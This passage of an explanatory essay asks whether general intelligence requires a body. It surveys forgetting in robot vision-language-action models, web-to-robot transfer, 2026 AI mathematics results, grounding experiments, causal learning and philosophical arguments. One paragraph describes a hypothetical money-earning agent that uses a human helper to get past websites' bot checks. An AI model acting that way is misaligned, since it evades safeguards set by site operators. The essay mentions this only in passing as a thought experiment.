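The damage is a case of catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a single weight $w$ affects both how a model answers questions and how it moves an arm. Answers are best at $w = 1$ and movements at $w = 3$, and each error is the squared distance from the best value. The VLM's weight starts at 1. Training on actions alone moves it to 3, where the movement error is 0 but the answer error has risen from 0 to 4. The answer error can rise because the training objective doesn't include it.

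A vision-language model has billions of weights, and many of them could serve both robot control and the model's earlier abilities. But robot recordings look very different from the web data the model learned from. *VLA-GSE* (2026) reports this mismatch as one explanation for forgetting.

Researchers measure forgetting by giving a model the same benchmark before and after action training. Yu and colleagues' benchmarks included POPE, which asks whether a certain object is in a picture. Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would score about 50%, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers, for example by producing nonsense or the same reply every time. Worse object recognition alone can't explain a score this low.

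Some of a model's earlier knowledge may survive robot training. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared the VLM PaliGemma with two VLAs that Physical Intelligence had built from it. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, PaliGemma scored 53.8, $\pi_0$-FAST scored 9.9 and $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 8.2. When asked to describe a picture, $\pi_{0.5}$ produced relevant fragments such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot" but no coherent description. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (November 2026) reports a similar diagnosis by the developers of ChatVLA, who mixed general conversation data into robot training to limit the damage. They sayordinary action training overwrites the links between images and words until a model can't describe the scene it is working in, an effect they call "spurious forgetting".

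Other losses seem more fundamental. *VLA-GSE* cites a test of the vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers, in a VLA called OpenVLA. The encoder could estimate depth before action training but failed at it afterward. Estimating depth is useful for reaching, so robot training can damage even an ability one would expect it to strengthen.

### Ways to keep the old abilities

The simplest remedy is to keep some general data in the training. In the example with one weight, this means adding the answer error to the objective, multiplied by some number $\lambda$:

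$$(w - 3)^2 + \lambda\,(w - 1)^2$$

The weight then settles at $(3 + \lambda)/(1 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ it settles at 2, and both errors are 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it settles at about 2.8, and the answer error is still 3.3, compared with 4 without general data.

*Qwen-VLA* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses little general vision-language data: it makes up 3.4% of the training mixture, compared with 74.2% for robot manipulation. Questions about driving scenes, exercises in locating objects and detailed descriptions of robot movements bring the vision-language total to 8.5%. In a later training stage, errors on language count a tenth as much as errors on actions.

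The Qwen Team also protects the VLM at the start of training. The part of the model that produces movements begins with random weights, so its early corrections could disturb the VLM before that part has learned anything useful. The team therefore keeps the VLM frozen while the movement part first learns to turn written instructions into movements. Qwen-VLA does well in the experiments, which cover robot manipulation and navigation, but these don't show whether 3.4% was enough to preserve the model's other abilities. Even 50% was not enough in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

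A safer method is to leave the original weights alone. Yu and colleagues' own model, TwinBrainVLA, contains two copies of the same VLM. One stays frozen, so it can't forget anything, while the other learns to control the robot. The learning copy can read the frozen copy's internal activations at every layer. On four simulated tasks, adding the frozen copy raised the average success rate from 52.5% to 58.4% with a 3-billion-parameter VLM. A single 7-billion-parameter model from the same family reached only 44.8%, so the extra weights alone don't explain the improvement. Knowledge insulation, which $\pi_{0.7}$ uses, is a milder version of the same idea, because it blocks only the action expert's corrections.

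*LangForce* (2026) addresses a different cause. A policy that has learned to ignore its instructions no longer uses language, so its ability to process language decays. LangForce adds a training objective that makes the movements depend on the instruction. Average success on the same four tasks rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. In example conversations, the model trained this way still replied sensibly, while the standard version had become incoherent even with text-only input.

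It is also possible to repair a model afterwards. Aissi and colleagues subtracted the VLM's weights from the VLA's, which gives the total change that action training made in each layer. They then split each change into separate components $D_k$ and added back an adjustable amount of each:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k D_k, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_k \le 1$$

Setting every $\alpha_k$ to 0 gives the original VLM, and setting every $\alpha_k$ to 1 gives the VLA. A short training run on captions and robot movements finds good values in between, while both models' weights stay fixed. The table shows averages for $\pi_{0.5}$, with robot success measured on three groups of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark.

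| Model | Questions about photographs | Questions about robot scenes | Robot success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma (the VLM) | 53.8 | 32.8 | 0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 8.2 | 2.9 | 91.3% |
| Merged, one $\alpha$ per layer | 38.2 | 25.9 | 4.3% |
| Merged, one $\alpha$ per component | 48.7 | 23.0 | 90.2% |

The last row shows that one set of weights can retain most of both abilities, so forgetting results largely from the training method. The robot score slightly overstates how well the method works, because the training run also used demonstrations from LIBERO.

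The middle column matters more for the question of general intelligence. It covers the state, location and appearance of objects in robot settings. If a model learned anything from robot training that it could put into words, the benefit should appear here first. Yet the merged model scores 23.0, while PaliGemma, which was never trained on robots, scores 32.8. The merging may have lost some of what the VLA had learned, but the scores show no gain from robot training.

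### Embodied-R1.5

The most favourable results come from *Embodied-R1.5* (June 2026). Yuan, Huang and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on more than 15 billion tokens about planning, correcting mistakes, spatial relations and pointing, then compared the resulting 8-billion-parameter model with the original on seven general vision benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen3-VL-8B | Embodied-R1.5 |
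|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | science diagrams | 85.7 | 83.3 |
| SEED | images in general | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| POPE | whether an object is present | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| MMMU | college-level questions with images | 52.0 | 54.8 |
| RealWorldQA | photographs of everyday scenes | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| ChartQA | charts | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ScienceQA | school science | 92.3 | 93.1 |

The average falls only from 78.6 to 78.3, which is remarkable compared with the collapse in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The gains on MMMU and ScienceQA are interesting because these two benchmarks come closest to non-physical reasoning, but the gains are small. On the usual MMMU set of 900 questions, 2.8 points is about 25 questions, not far beyond what chance could produce.

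It's also unlikely that robot actions caused them, because Embodied-R1.5 did not learn to produce motor commands. It outputs text, including coordinates of points and paths in an image. The closest its training comes to action is tracing the path a robot's gripper took in a recording. Yuan and colleagues also built a version that controls motors, Embodied-R1.5-VLA, but the scores in the table are for the version that doesn't.

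The added question-answering data is a more plausible cause. Yuan and colleagues mixed in general questions, captions and reasoning problems to prevent forgetting. In the reinforcement learning stage, they also rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice questions and mathematical problems. MMMU and ScienceQA consist largely of multiple-choice questions, so practice with the format may have helped. That can't fully explain the results, because AI2D is also multiple-choice and its score fell. Yuan and colleagues compare several training recipes, but they don't test the effect of the general data by comparing versions with and without it.

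The gains don't look like a general improvement either. Compared with the original VLM, Embodied-R1.5 gained 13.6 points on pointing, 11.1 on planning and correction, and 3.2 on spatial understanding, but lost 0.2 on the general benchmarks. So the benefit shrinks as the tests get further from what the model practised. If physical knowledge had carried over to other subjects, one would expect RealWorldQA, which uses everyday scenes, to improve before college exams do, but it fell by 1.9 points.

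*Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025) reports a similar result for RoboTracer, a model that draws paths for a robot to follow. After training on a mixture that included general data, it scores about the same as its base model on public benchmarks, or slightly better. Both results show that a VLM can learn about robot tasks without losing much of its other abilities. Researchers have barely tested whether learning to act improves a model's non-physical reasoning.

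### From web knowledge to robots

There is much better evidence for transfer in the opposite direction, from general data to robots. The idea became popular in 2023 with RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that represented movements as tokens so that a VLM could learn to produce them in the same way as words. Its developers argued that it transferred knowledge from the web to robot control. According to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), training on vision-language data alongside robot data helps robots follow new instructions, work against unfamiliar backgrounds and handle objects they haven't seen before.

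The most careful comparison is *VLM4VLA* (2026). Zhang, Chen and colleagues turned nine VLMs into robot policies in the same way, adding less than 1% new parameters to each, and tested them in three simulators. Policies that started from random weights instead of a VLM failed almost completely in two of the simulators. This is strong evidence that learning from images and text gives a robot something it needs.

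VLMs that scored higher on general questions did not reliably make better robot policies. They tended to do better at control in Calvin, where the robot follows up to five instructions in a row, but there was no clear relation in the other two simulators, SimplerEnv and LIBERO. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, came last in Calvin but had the highest success rate in SimplerEnv, at 60.4%, compared with 44.8% for a Qwen model with about 31 billion parameters.

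The SimplerEnv results are weaker evidence than the LIBERO results, because each model made only 96 attempts on SimplerEnv, compared with 500 on LIBERO. The margin of error on SimplerEnv is about 10 points either way, and most of the nine scores lie within that distance of each other. On LIBERO, Kosmos-2 scored 55.0%, while most of the larger models scored between 43% and 47%.

In *Vlaser*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra training in embodied reasoning makes a model better at controlling a robot arm as well as at answering questions. They used InternVL3-2B, a small vision-language model. Training on their full data set of six million examples raised its average score on 12 embodied-reasoning benchmarks from 15.2 to 45.3. They then built robot policies from several versions of the model. One version had been trained only on the examples aimed at those benchmarks, and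 another on questions about images from the simulated robots that the policies would later control.

| Simulated robot | Original VLM | With embodied reasoning | With questions about the robot's own scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 41.8% | 43.2% | 65.1% |
| Google robot, usual scenes | 64.0% | 68.7% | 76.2% |
| Google robot, altered scenes | 54.7% | 51.3% | 59.0% |
| Two-armed Aloha | 55.8% | 54.5% | 67.5% |

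Better embodied reasoning made little difference to control, but questions about the robot's own scenes helped in every comparison. The kind of question hardly mattered. On the WidowX arm, the success rate was 62.6% with general questions, 60.8% with spatial questions and 62.0% with questions about locating objects. This suggests that the model benefited mainly from getting used to the images, which is also Yang and colleagues' explanation.

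Zhang and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models on seven kinds of embodied task, such as pointing and estimating depth. One data set improved a model's pointing by about 20%, but none of the policies built from the fine-tuned models beat the one built from the original VLM. The version that lost the least performance was trained on a mixture that included a lot of general data.

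Embodied-R1.5 is a partial exception. On LIBERO, a policy built from it reached 92.0% success after 10,000 training steps, compared with 82.0% for one built from Qwen3-VL-8B. After 80,000 steps, the figures were 97.0% and 96.0%. The main benefit was therefore faster learning, although both final scores were too close to 100% to show a large difference.

Yuan and colleagues also tested Embodied-R1.5 without any action training. The model pointed to where the robot should grasp or press, and conventional software carried out the movement. On seven simulated tasks it succeeded 65.0% of the time, compared with 72.9% for $\pi_{0.5}$ after 400 demonstrations of each task. A model that only chooses where to put the gripper can therefore succeed often when conventional software can handle the rest.

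Controlling a robot seems to require different visual information from describing an image. The description "a cup on the table" is correct wherever on the table the cup stands, but a gripper that is 3 cm off will miss the cup. When Zhang and colleagues froze the vision encoder during robot training, the average number of Calvin instructions the PaliGemma policy completed fell from 3.5 out of five to 0.5. Freezing the part that represents words made almost no difference.

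To test whether the problem was just the artificial look of simulators, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on question-and-answer data to predict a robot's actions from photographs of real scenes. They then froze its vision encoder and trained a policy on top. The policy succeeded on 45.7% of SimplerEnv tasks, compared with 27.6% without the fine-tuning. When the encoder was also frozen during fine-tuning, success was only 28.0%.

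So training on motor commands teaches a model to extract something from images that web data had not taught it. This may also help explain forgetting, because an encoder that changes to suit controlling the gripper no longer gives the language part the input it learned to use. Researchers could test with little extra work whether the new visual information is useful for anything besides control. They could give the model that learned to predict actions a general benchmark such as MMMU, and compare it with a copy trained to answer ordinary questions about the same photographs.

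## What can be learned without a robot body

In 2026, models without bodies solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, which suggests that abstract reasoning does not depend on having a body.

In May, a model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). Erdős thought no arrangement could do much better than a square grid. The model found arrangements that do, using algebraic number theory, which mathematicians had not expected to matter for this problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September, 10,000 AI agents run by OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They proved that a solution can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as the fluid's speed grows without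 limit. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

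### A proof about focusing waves

OpenAI's October proof of the local smoothing conjecture is worth examining closely because its subject is physical. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is roughly that a wave can focus very sharply only for a very short time.

If a ring-shaped wave with a radius of 1 metre and a width of 1 cm travels inwards at 1 metre per second, it collapses after a second into a spot about 1 cm across. The spot contains all the ring's energy, so the wave is more than ten times as high as before. But the spot lasts only about a hundredth of a second, so a photograph taken at a random moment during that second would have about a 1% chance of catching the peak.

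A single ring is easy to analyse, but the conjecture covers every possible wave, in any number of dimensions, including waves that focus in many places at different moments. Mathematicians often treat such a wave as a bundle of narrow beams and ask how much the beams can overlap. This approach connects the problem with the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a region can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction. A proof of local smoothing would also prove the Kakeya conjecture and another central one, Stein's restriction conjecture.

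Mathematicians had already solved parts of this problem. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) recounts that Guth, Wang and Zhang proved local smoothing for two-dimensional space in 2019, and that Wang and Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settled the other two conjectures. The key to the proof was a new auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and published both on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data", which mathematicians still have to turn into understanding.

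A mathematician working on this problem can picture ripples and needles, and has watched water and handled sticks since childhood. The model found a proof without any such experience of its own. The proof doesn't show whether the model has some internal equivalent of those pictures.

### What the proofs rule out

Mathematics is only one part of general intelligence, even under the cognitive definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, raised this objection to OpenAI's earlier release of results on 372 problems. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) writes that the system could be a step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a computer can check the answers. OpenAI had disclosed too little about the system for outsiders to tell which.

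*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results cover most of the broad areas of mathematics, and that only 21% are counterexamples, which a system might find by searching through many cases. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture is harder to explain in Marcus's way, because OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at that problem. The proofs refute the claim that abstract reasoning at the highest level requires a robot body, but they can't show that these models are good at everything a well-educated adult can do.

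Current models from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show that general intelligence can develop from text alone, because they also take in images and practise in software, where they write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The proof checker Lean can provide the same kind of practice, because it accepts or rejects each step of a proof. In the notation of the sensorimotor loop, the next line of the proof is the action $a_t$, and Lean's response is the observation $o_{t+1}$. AlphaProof, the example that Silver and Sutton use, learned from millions of such exchanges. Current models have no physical sensors or motors, but they do have some perception and a lot of interaction. To find out how much the interaction matters, a laboratory would have to train a comparable model without it.

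### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. AI work on abstract problems has since moved from checkers to the Riemann hypothesis, while Figure's humanoid robot put away all the toys in only 40% of its attempts in unfamiliar homes.

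Moravec's explanation was that evolution has been refining animals' ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and people are not yet very good at it. Walking across a room feels easy only because the difficult parts happen unconsciously.

A more mundane explanation is that robots have less data to learn from. People have written down an enormous amount of mathematics, and a computer can check a new proof without anyone's help. But nobody has recorded the forces in a billion grasps, and a person has to reset the scene after each failed attempt. If data is the main obstacle, robots should catch up as recordings accumulate. Figure's results fit this, since its robot tidied far better after learning from video of people doing chores. The two explanations are compatible, because evolution may be why people can learn to grasp from so few attempts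 of their own.

Moravec also made a bolder claim, that deliberate reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. This may be true of people, and if it is also true of machines, the models that proved these theorems must have learned the supporting knowledge from text and images. Psychologists have tried to measure how much of this knowledge a language model can learn that way.

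### Rating a flower

The best-known attempt is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers used two existing collections of ratings, in which about 4,300 people had scored words on 18 features. The questions included how exciting or calming a word is, and how much people experience "flower" by smelling or through actions of the torso. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini the same questions about 4,442 words, four times each.

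They then checked whether a model's ratings agreed with a person's about as closely as two people's ratings agreed with each other. They tested four models, so each feature had four comparisons.

| Kind of feature | Examples | Comparisons in which the model did about as well as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7 features) | pleasantness, excitement, size | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory (6 features) | touch, smell, taste | 4 of 24 |
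| Motor (5 features) | hand and arm, foot and leg | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 achieved all six successes in the last two rows. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives some of the exact correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means that both put the words in the same order, and 0 means no relation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both exceeded 0.90 for pleasantness, but for actions of the foot and leg, GPT-3.5 reached 0.38 and GPT-4 reached 0.58.

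GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, and the other two models from text alone. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation for how much people experience something by seeing rose from 0.27 to 0.76. Correlations generally improved most for the features most closely tied to vision. How closely a feature is tied to vision accounts for 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models, but only 26% between the two Google models.

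That is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways besides being trained on images. GPT-3.5 was also already close to people's ratings on pleasantness, so some of the visual features had more room to improve. A clean test would be to train the same model with and without images.

The touch ratings are more surprising. GPT-4 has never touched anything, yet its ratings for touch and for actions of the hand and arm agreed with a person's as closely as another person's would. So a model can recover at least some knowledge about a sense or a limb that it lacks. Xu and colleagues still conclude that human-like concepts appear to require a considerable amount of sensorimotor input. They suggest that the motor ratings were especially weak because knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, or because people may write less about movement.

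Some evidence favours the second explanation. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which models performed substantially better after training on some of the human ratings, even though they gained no new senses or limbs.

All four models in the original comparison are now old. The newest test, *The Grounding Gap* (2026), covers 21 models and uses a more open-ended task. People and models list the properties that come to mind for abstract concepts, and the researchers compare how much the lists draw on things like perception, action, feelings and social life. The models' lists differed from people's by a large and consistent margin, though the gap was smaller when the models only had to give ratings. The researchers also found internal features in two of Google's Gemma 3 models that correspond to sensorimotor, emotional and social aspects of meaning.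 One reading is that newer models have more of this knowledge than their lists suggest, but don't use it where a person would.

These are measures of how human-like a concept is, not how useful it is. A model can associate different properties with "infinity" than people do and still prove theorems about it.

Language models are an imperfect test of what language can teach without the senses. Their training text comes from people who could see and smell, so even a text-only model learns from other people's sensory experience. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, regard the models as a powerful tool for separating the contributions of different kinds of experience. The ratings show how much sensory experience writing conveys, but they can't show what a mind could learn if nobody had ever had a body.

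### The kittens on the carousel

A learner who reads about a flower or watches a film of one doesn't control what comes next. Held and Hein's 1963 kitten experiment is the classic evidence that this control matters.

In one experiment, kittens lived in the dark except for three hours a day. During those hours, two of them were at opposite ends of a pivoted bar inside a striped cylinder. One walked in a harness while the other sat in a small gondola. Chains made the gondola copy the walking kitten's movements, so both kittens saw much the same stripes pass.

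After about 30 hours of this, the researchers tested the kittens. When someone lowered them towards a table, the walking kittens stretched out their paws in time to meet the edge, but the carried kittens did not. The researchers also put them on a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The walking kittens always stepped onto the shallow side, while the carried kittens chose each side about equally often.

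In a less famous part of the experiment, the researchers then let the carried kittens run freely in a lit room, and after two days the kittens passed the tests. Perhaps the 30 hours of watching had already taught them most of what they needed, and they only had to connect it to their own movements.

That points to a weakness in the tests, which all required the kittens to move. A kitten that could judge depth perfectly but had never learned to guide its paws by sight would fail them, so the results are better evidence about visually guided movement than about seeing.

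Another objection is that the carried kittens may have stopped paying attention because nothing they saw depended on what they did. In 1970, Hein, Held and Gower tried to control for differences between animals by putting each kitten through both conditions, with one eye open while it walked and the other open while it was carried. The kitten could guide its movements only with the eye it had used when walking. This doesn't rule out the objection, because a kitten may also pay less attention while it is carried. In 1988, Walk, Shepherd and Miller gave restrained kittens something interesting to watch, toy cars racing round a track, and these kittens learned to avoid the deep side of the glass. Attention can therefore produce at least some of the learning that Held and Hein attributed to self-directed movement.

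Meta's world model V-JEPA 2 learned in a similar order to the carried kittens. It learned from video first, and then needed relatively few robot recordings to learn how commands move a robot arm.

### What watching leaves open

For some questions, no amount of attentive watching is enough. Suppose a camera films a conveyor belt with a green light above it. The belt sometimes moves and sometimes stands still, and whenever the light comes on, it does so a moment before the belt would start. The recordings contain 100 clips:

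| | Belt moves | Belt stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 45 | 5 |
| Light off | 5 | 45 |

The light predicts the belt very well. But there are at least two possible reasons:

1. A sensor detects the light and starts the belt.
2. An operator out of view presses a button half the time. The button turns on the light and, a moment later, usually starts the belt. The light itself does nothing.

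With suitable numbers, both explanations produce exactly this table, and a million more clips would only show the same percentages. The order of events doesn't distinguish them either, because the light comes first in both.

Now suppose the robot reaches over and turns on the light itself, at random moments. Causal researchers write the chance that the belt then moves as

$$P(\text{belt moves} \mid do(\text{light on}))$$

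where $do$ means that somebody forced the light on instead of just finding it on. Under the first explanation, this chance is 90%. Under the second, the light no longer reveals anything about the button. The operator presses it half the time regardless, so the chance is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 50\%$. If the belt moves in nine of ten such trials, the first explanation makes that result about 40 times as likely as the second does.

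Ten seconds of acting can therefore settle a question that years of film can't, but the experiment doesn't require a robot body. A program connected to the light switch could run it too. A model could also learn the answer from film if the film showed an inspector flicking the light on and off at random. Recordings leave causes uncertain when nobody in them intervenes, or when those who do always follow the same habits.

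### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Human text contains many descriptions of interventions and their results, such as laboratory reports and complaints about software updates. Lampinen and colleagues tested what a model can learn from such records in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023).

The simplest task used a simulated system of five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. The connections changed from one episode to the next. An expert program first changed the variables to see what happened, then used what it found to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network learned by imitating recordings of the expert and never changed the variables itself during training.

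The researchers made sure that D never affected E in those recordings, even indirectly. They then let the network act for the first time, in systems where changing D was the best way to increase E. The network tried out the variables, discovered the effect of D and used it. A network that had merely memorised which variables tend to matter would not have changed D.

So a system can learn how to experiment by watching, and then use that skill to find a cause whose effects it has never seen. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results in a more complex simulated world, where explanations in words helped the learner when the training data left several rules equally plausible. They also found that a language model trained only to predict text could experiment in this way when its prompt included a few worked examples with explanations.

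This is strong evidence that a model doesn't have to act while it learns in order to understand intervention. But acting was still necessary. Someone else had to perform the experiments in the recordings, and the network had to act during the test to find out what D did, because a general strategy alone isn't enough to determine whether a particular light starts a particular belt.

### What a capable agent must have learned

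Two mathematical results address what any agent must have learned if it performs well enough, rather than what a certain kind of training can teach.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change in many different ways. Suppose a robot should reach onto the belt for a dropped part only if the chance of the belt moving is below 70%. Normally, it can wait whenever the light is on, without any idea why that works. Then someone turns on the light by hand. If the light starts the belt, the robot should wait, because the chance of movement is 90%. If the operator's button starts it, the robot should reach, because the chance is 50%. An agent that gets all such cases right must distinguish the two explanations. Richens and Everitt prove that its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct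 the causal structure, approximately if the agent is good and exactly if it is perfect. (Their proof covers decisions that don't themselves affect the events in question, as reaching for the part doesn't affect the belt.)

Richens and colleagues extended this in 2025 to agents that pursue goals over many steps, in *General agents contain world models*. Their proof shows how to extract the agent's predictions from its choices. Suppose that when a robot pushes a box on a carpet, the box slides 60% of the time. Someone offers the robot a choice between two goals for its next ten pushes:

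- the box slides at most $k$ times
- the box slides more than $k$ times

With $k = 2$, a competent robot picks the second goal, and with $k = 9$ it picks the first. It should switch between $k = 5$, where the first goal has a 37% chance of success, and $k = 6$, where it has a 62% chance. An observer who sees the switch can conclude that the robot expects the box to slide between about 55% and 65% of the time. With 100 pushes instead of ten, a perfect robot's switch would give the figure to within about one percentage point. The estimate is less exact for a less reliable robot, but it still improves as the goals get longer. Agents that consider only the immediate result of each action don't need such a model.

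By this argument, Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model can't hold for a robot that is good at a wide range of long tasks, because its policy must contain predictions about the world, even if nobody built them in. But the proof assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of its surroundings, which no robot in a kitchen can do.

The theorems also don't require a body, so they apply to a program that manages files as much as to an arm that moves boxes. They hold whether the agent's knowledge came from its own trials, other people's trials or its designers. But they guarantee a model only of the surroundings in which the agent is competent. For example, a system that reliably reaches distant goals when constructing proofs in Lean must be able to predict how Lean will respond, but it need not know anything about sticky carpets.

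The 2024 result, together with the conveyor belt, does show a limit on passive learning. If an agent's data fit two causal explanations that call for different decisions, the data alone can't make the agent robust. The agent also needs an experiment, its own or someone else's, or a prior assumption that happens to be right.

### People born blind or without hands

People born blind offer a more direct test of what a mind can learn without a particular kind of experience, because they have never seen a colour but have heard others talk about colours all their lives.

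In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups judged that two bananas are more likely than two cars to be the same colour, and that two stop signs probably match. They gave similar reasons, such as that the colour of a stop sign has a purpose. They also agreed about invented objects, which nobody could have described to them before. The philosopher John Locke had thought nearly the opposite, that a blind person could learn isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, without really understanding colour.

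In 2019, Kim, Elli and Bedny asked blind and sighted people to sort animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed least about colour. Colour is easy to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering what others say. Kim and colleagues think that blind people instead infer much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example, someone who learns that an unfamiliar creature is a bird can infer that it has feathers and a beak.

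Like the blind adults, a language model may give unusual answers about how people perceive things and still understand much of how those things work. A low score on a sensory feature in the word ratings is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the whole concept.

In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Vannuscorps and Caramazza found across eight experiments that people born with absent or severely shortened arms could recognise, predict and remember arm and hand actions as efficiently as other people. This is evidence against the theory that people understand what others are doing by simulating the same movement in their own motor system, because someone born without arms has never made a hand movement to simulate.

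Their later work, from 2023, qualifies this. They showed animations to people born without arms, using a few points of light to mark the joints of a moving body. The participants recognised arm and leg actions equally well when the animations were clear, but were less accurate for arm actions when the animations were degraded. Having made a movement seems to help a person recognise it under difficult conditions, but does not seem necessary for understanding it.

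These findings are strong evidence against any claim that a concept requires the matching sense or limb. They can't show that a mind could do without a body, because everyone studied had one. A blind child explores a banana by touch, taste and smell. Many people born without arms handle cups and pens with their feet, so they know a great deal about gripping. Both groups also have brains that evolved in ancestors who could see and grasp, and blind people learned the facts about colour from sighted people. A language model has no sense of touch or feet to use instead, and nobody can study a person who has no body.

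## Arguments on whether general intelligence needs a body

Much of the case that general intelligence needs a body rests on philosophical argument, because nobody can compare people who have bodies with people who don't. Six arguments recur. Some would rule out a chatbot but allow a simulated robot, while others would rule out any system that can't do physical tasks such as making coffee.

### Meaning and bodily contact

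One argument starts from the symbol grounding problem:

1. A system understands a word only if something connects the word to the thing it is about.
2. Only sensing and handling things can make that connection.
3. General intelligence requires understanding.
4. Therefore, general intelligence requires a body.

The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy hold that word meaning in both people and AI systems "must be grounded in perception and action" (cited in Chalmers, 2024, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*). In a statement published with the paper by Fellous and colleagues, the neuroscientist Joe Paton asks how a language model could understand the word "grasp" if it has never grasped anything.

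Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence requires grounding but argue that grounding doesn't require a body. In their view, a symbol gets its meaning from consistent causal links to something outside the symbols, which could be a digital environment. They imagine a language model that runs on a server, keeps its memories in files, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes and data processing, work out which pays better and do more of that. The word "payment" would then be linked to changes in the agent's balance that affect its next decision, and not only to related words such as "invoice".

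The agent does rely on a human helper's body to transfer money and get past websites' bot checks. But the helper only follows instructions, and the work itself doesn't require hands. A more serious limit is that an agent's interactions can ground only the words for things it interacts with. This agent could learn what "payment" means, but its work would teach it little about "slippery".

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, goes further and denies that thought requires senses. He counts the sense of one's own body as a sense, and says his argument applies equally to the claim that thought requires movement. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything or even form a mental image. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created floating in the air, unable to see, with his limbs held apart so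 that they couldn't feel each other. Avicenna was sure that this man would still affirm his own existence. But the floating man has eyes and skin that would work if he could use them, so Chalmers imagines an AI system that has no senses and proves there are infinitely many prime numbers.

A pure thinker, meaning a system that can think but cannot sense, seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers several such reasons and finds much the same flaw in each. For example, some philosophers say that thinking partly consists of processes in the body. This is plausible for some thinking, but it would rule out a pure thinker only if it were true of all thinking, including arithmetic, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

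Conceivability is an unreliable guide to what is possible, since someone who knew no chemistry could conceive of water without hydrogen. Chalmers anticipates this objection. If scientists discovered a hidden bodily ingredient in all human thought, a machine that lacked it but otherwise did everything thinkers do would be "schminking" instead of thinking. Chalmers says schminking would be on a par with thinking in many ways. That seems right for general intelligence, which is about what a system can learn and do.

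Chalmers says that a pure thinker, which has no senses, could have concepts such as number, cause and self, but he accepts that it could not fully understand redness, pain or dancing. It also couldn't think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to him. Language would fill many of these gaps. Most people who think about Obama have never met him and are connected to him only through other people's words and pictures. A system that exchanges text with people could be connected to him in a similar way. Chalmers argues that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent language models from thinking, but he doesn't claim that current ones do.

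His argument also leaves open how such a mind could come about. A pure thinker might be possible in principle but impossible to train, because it would receive no data.

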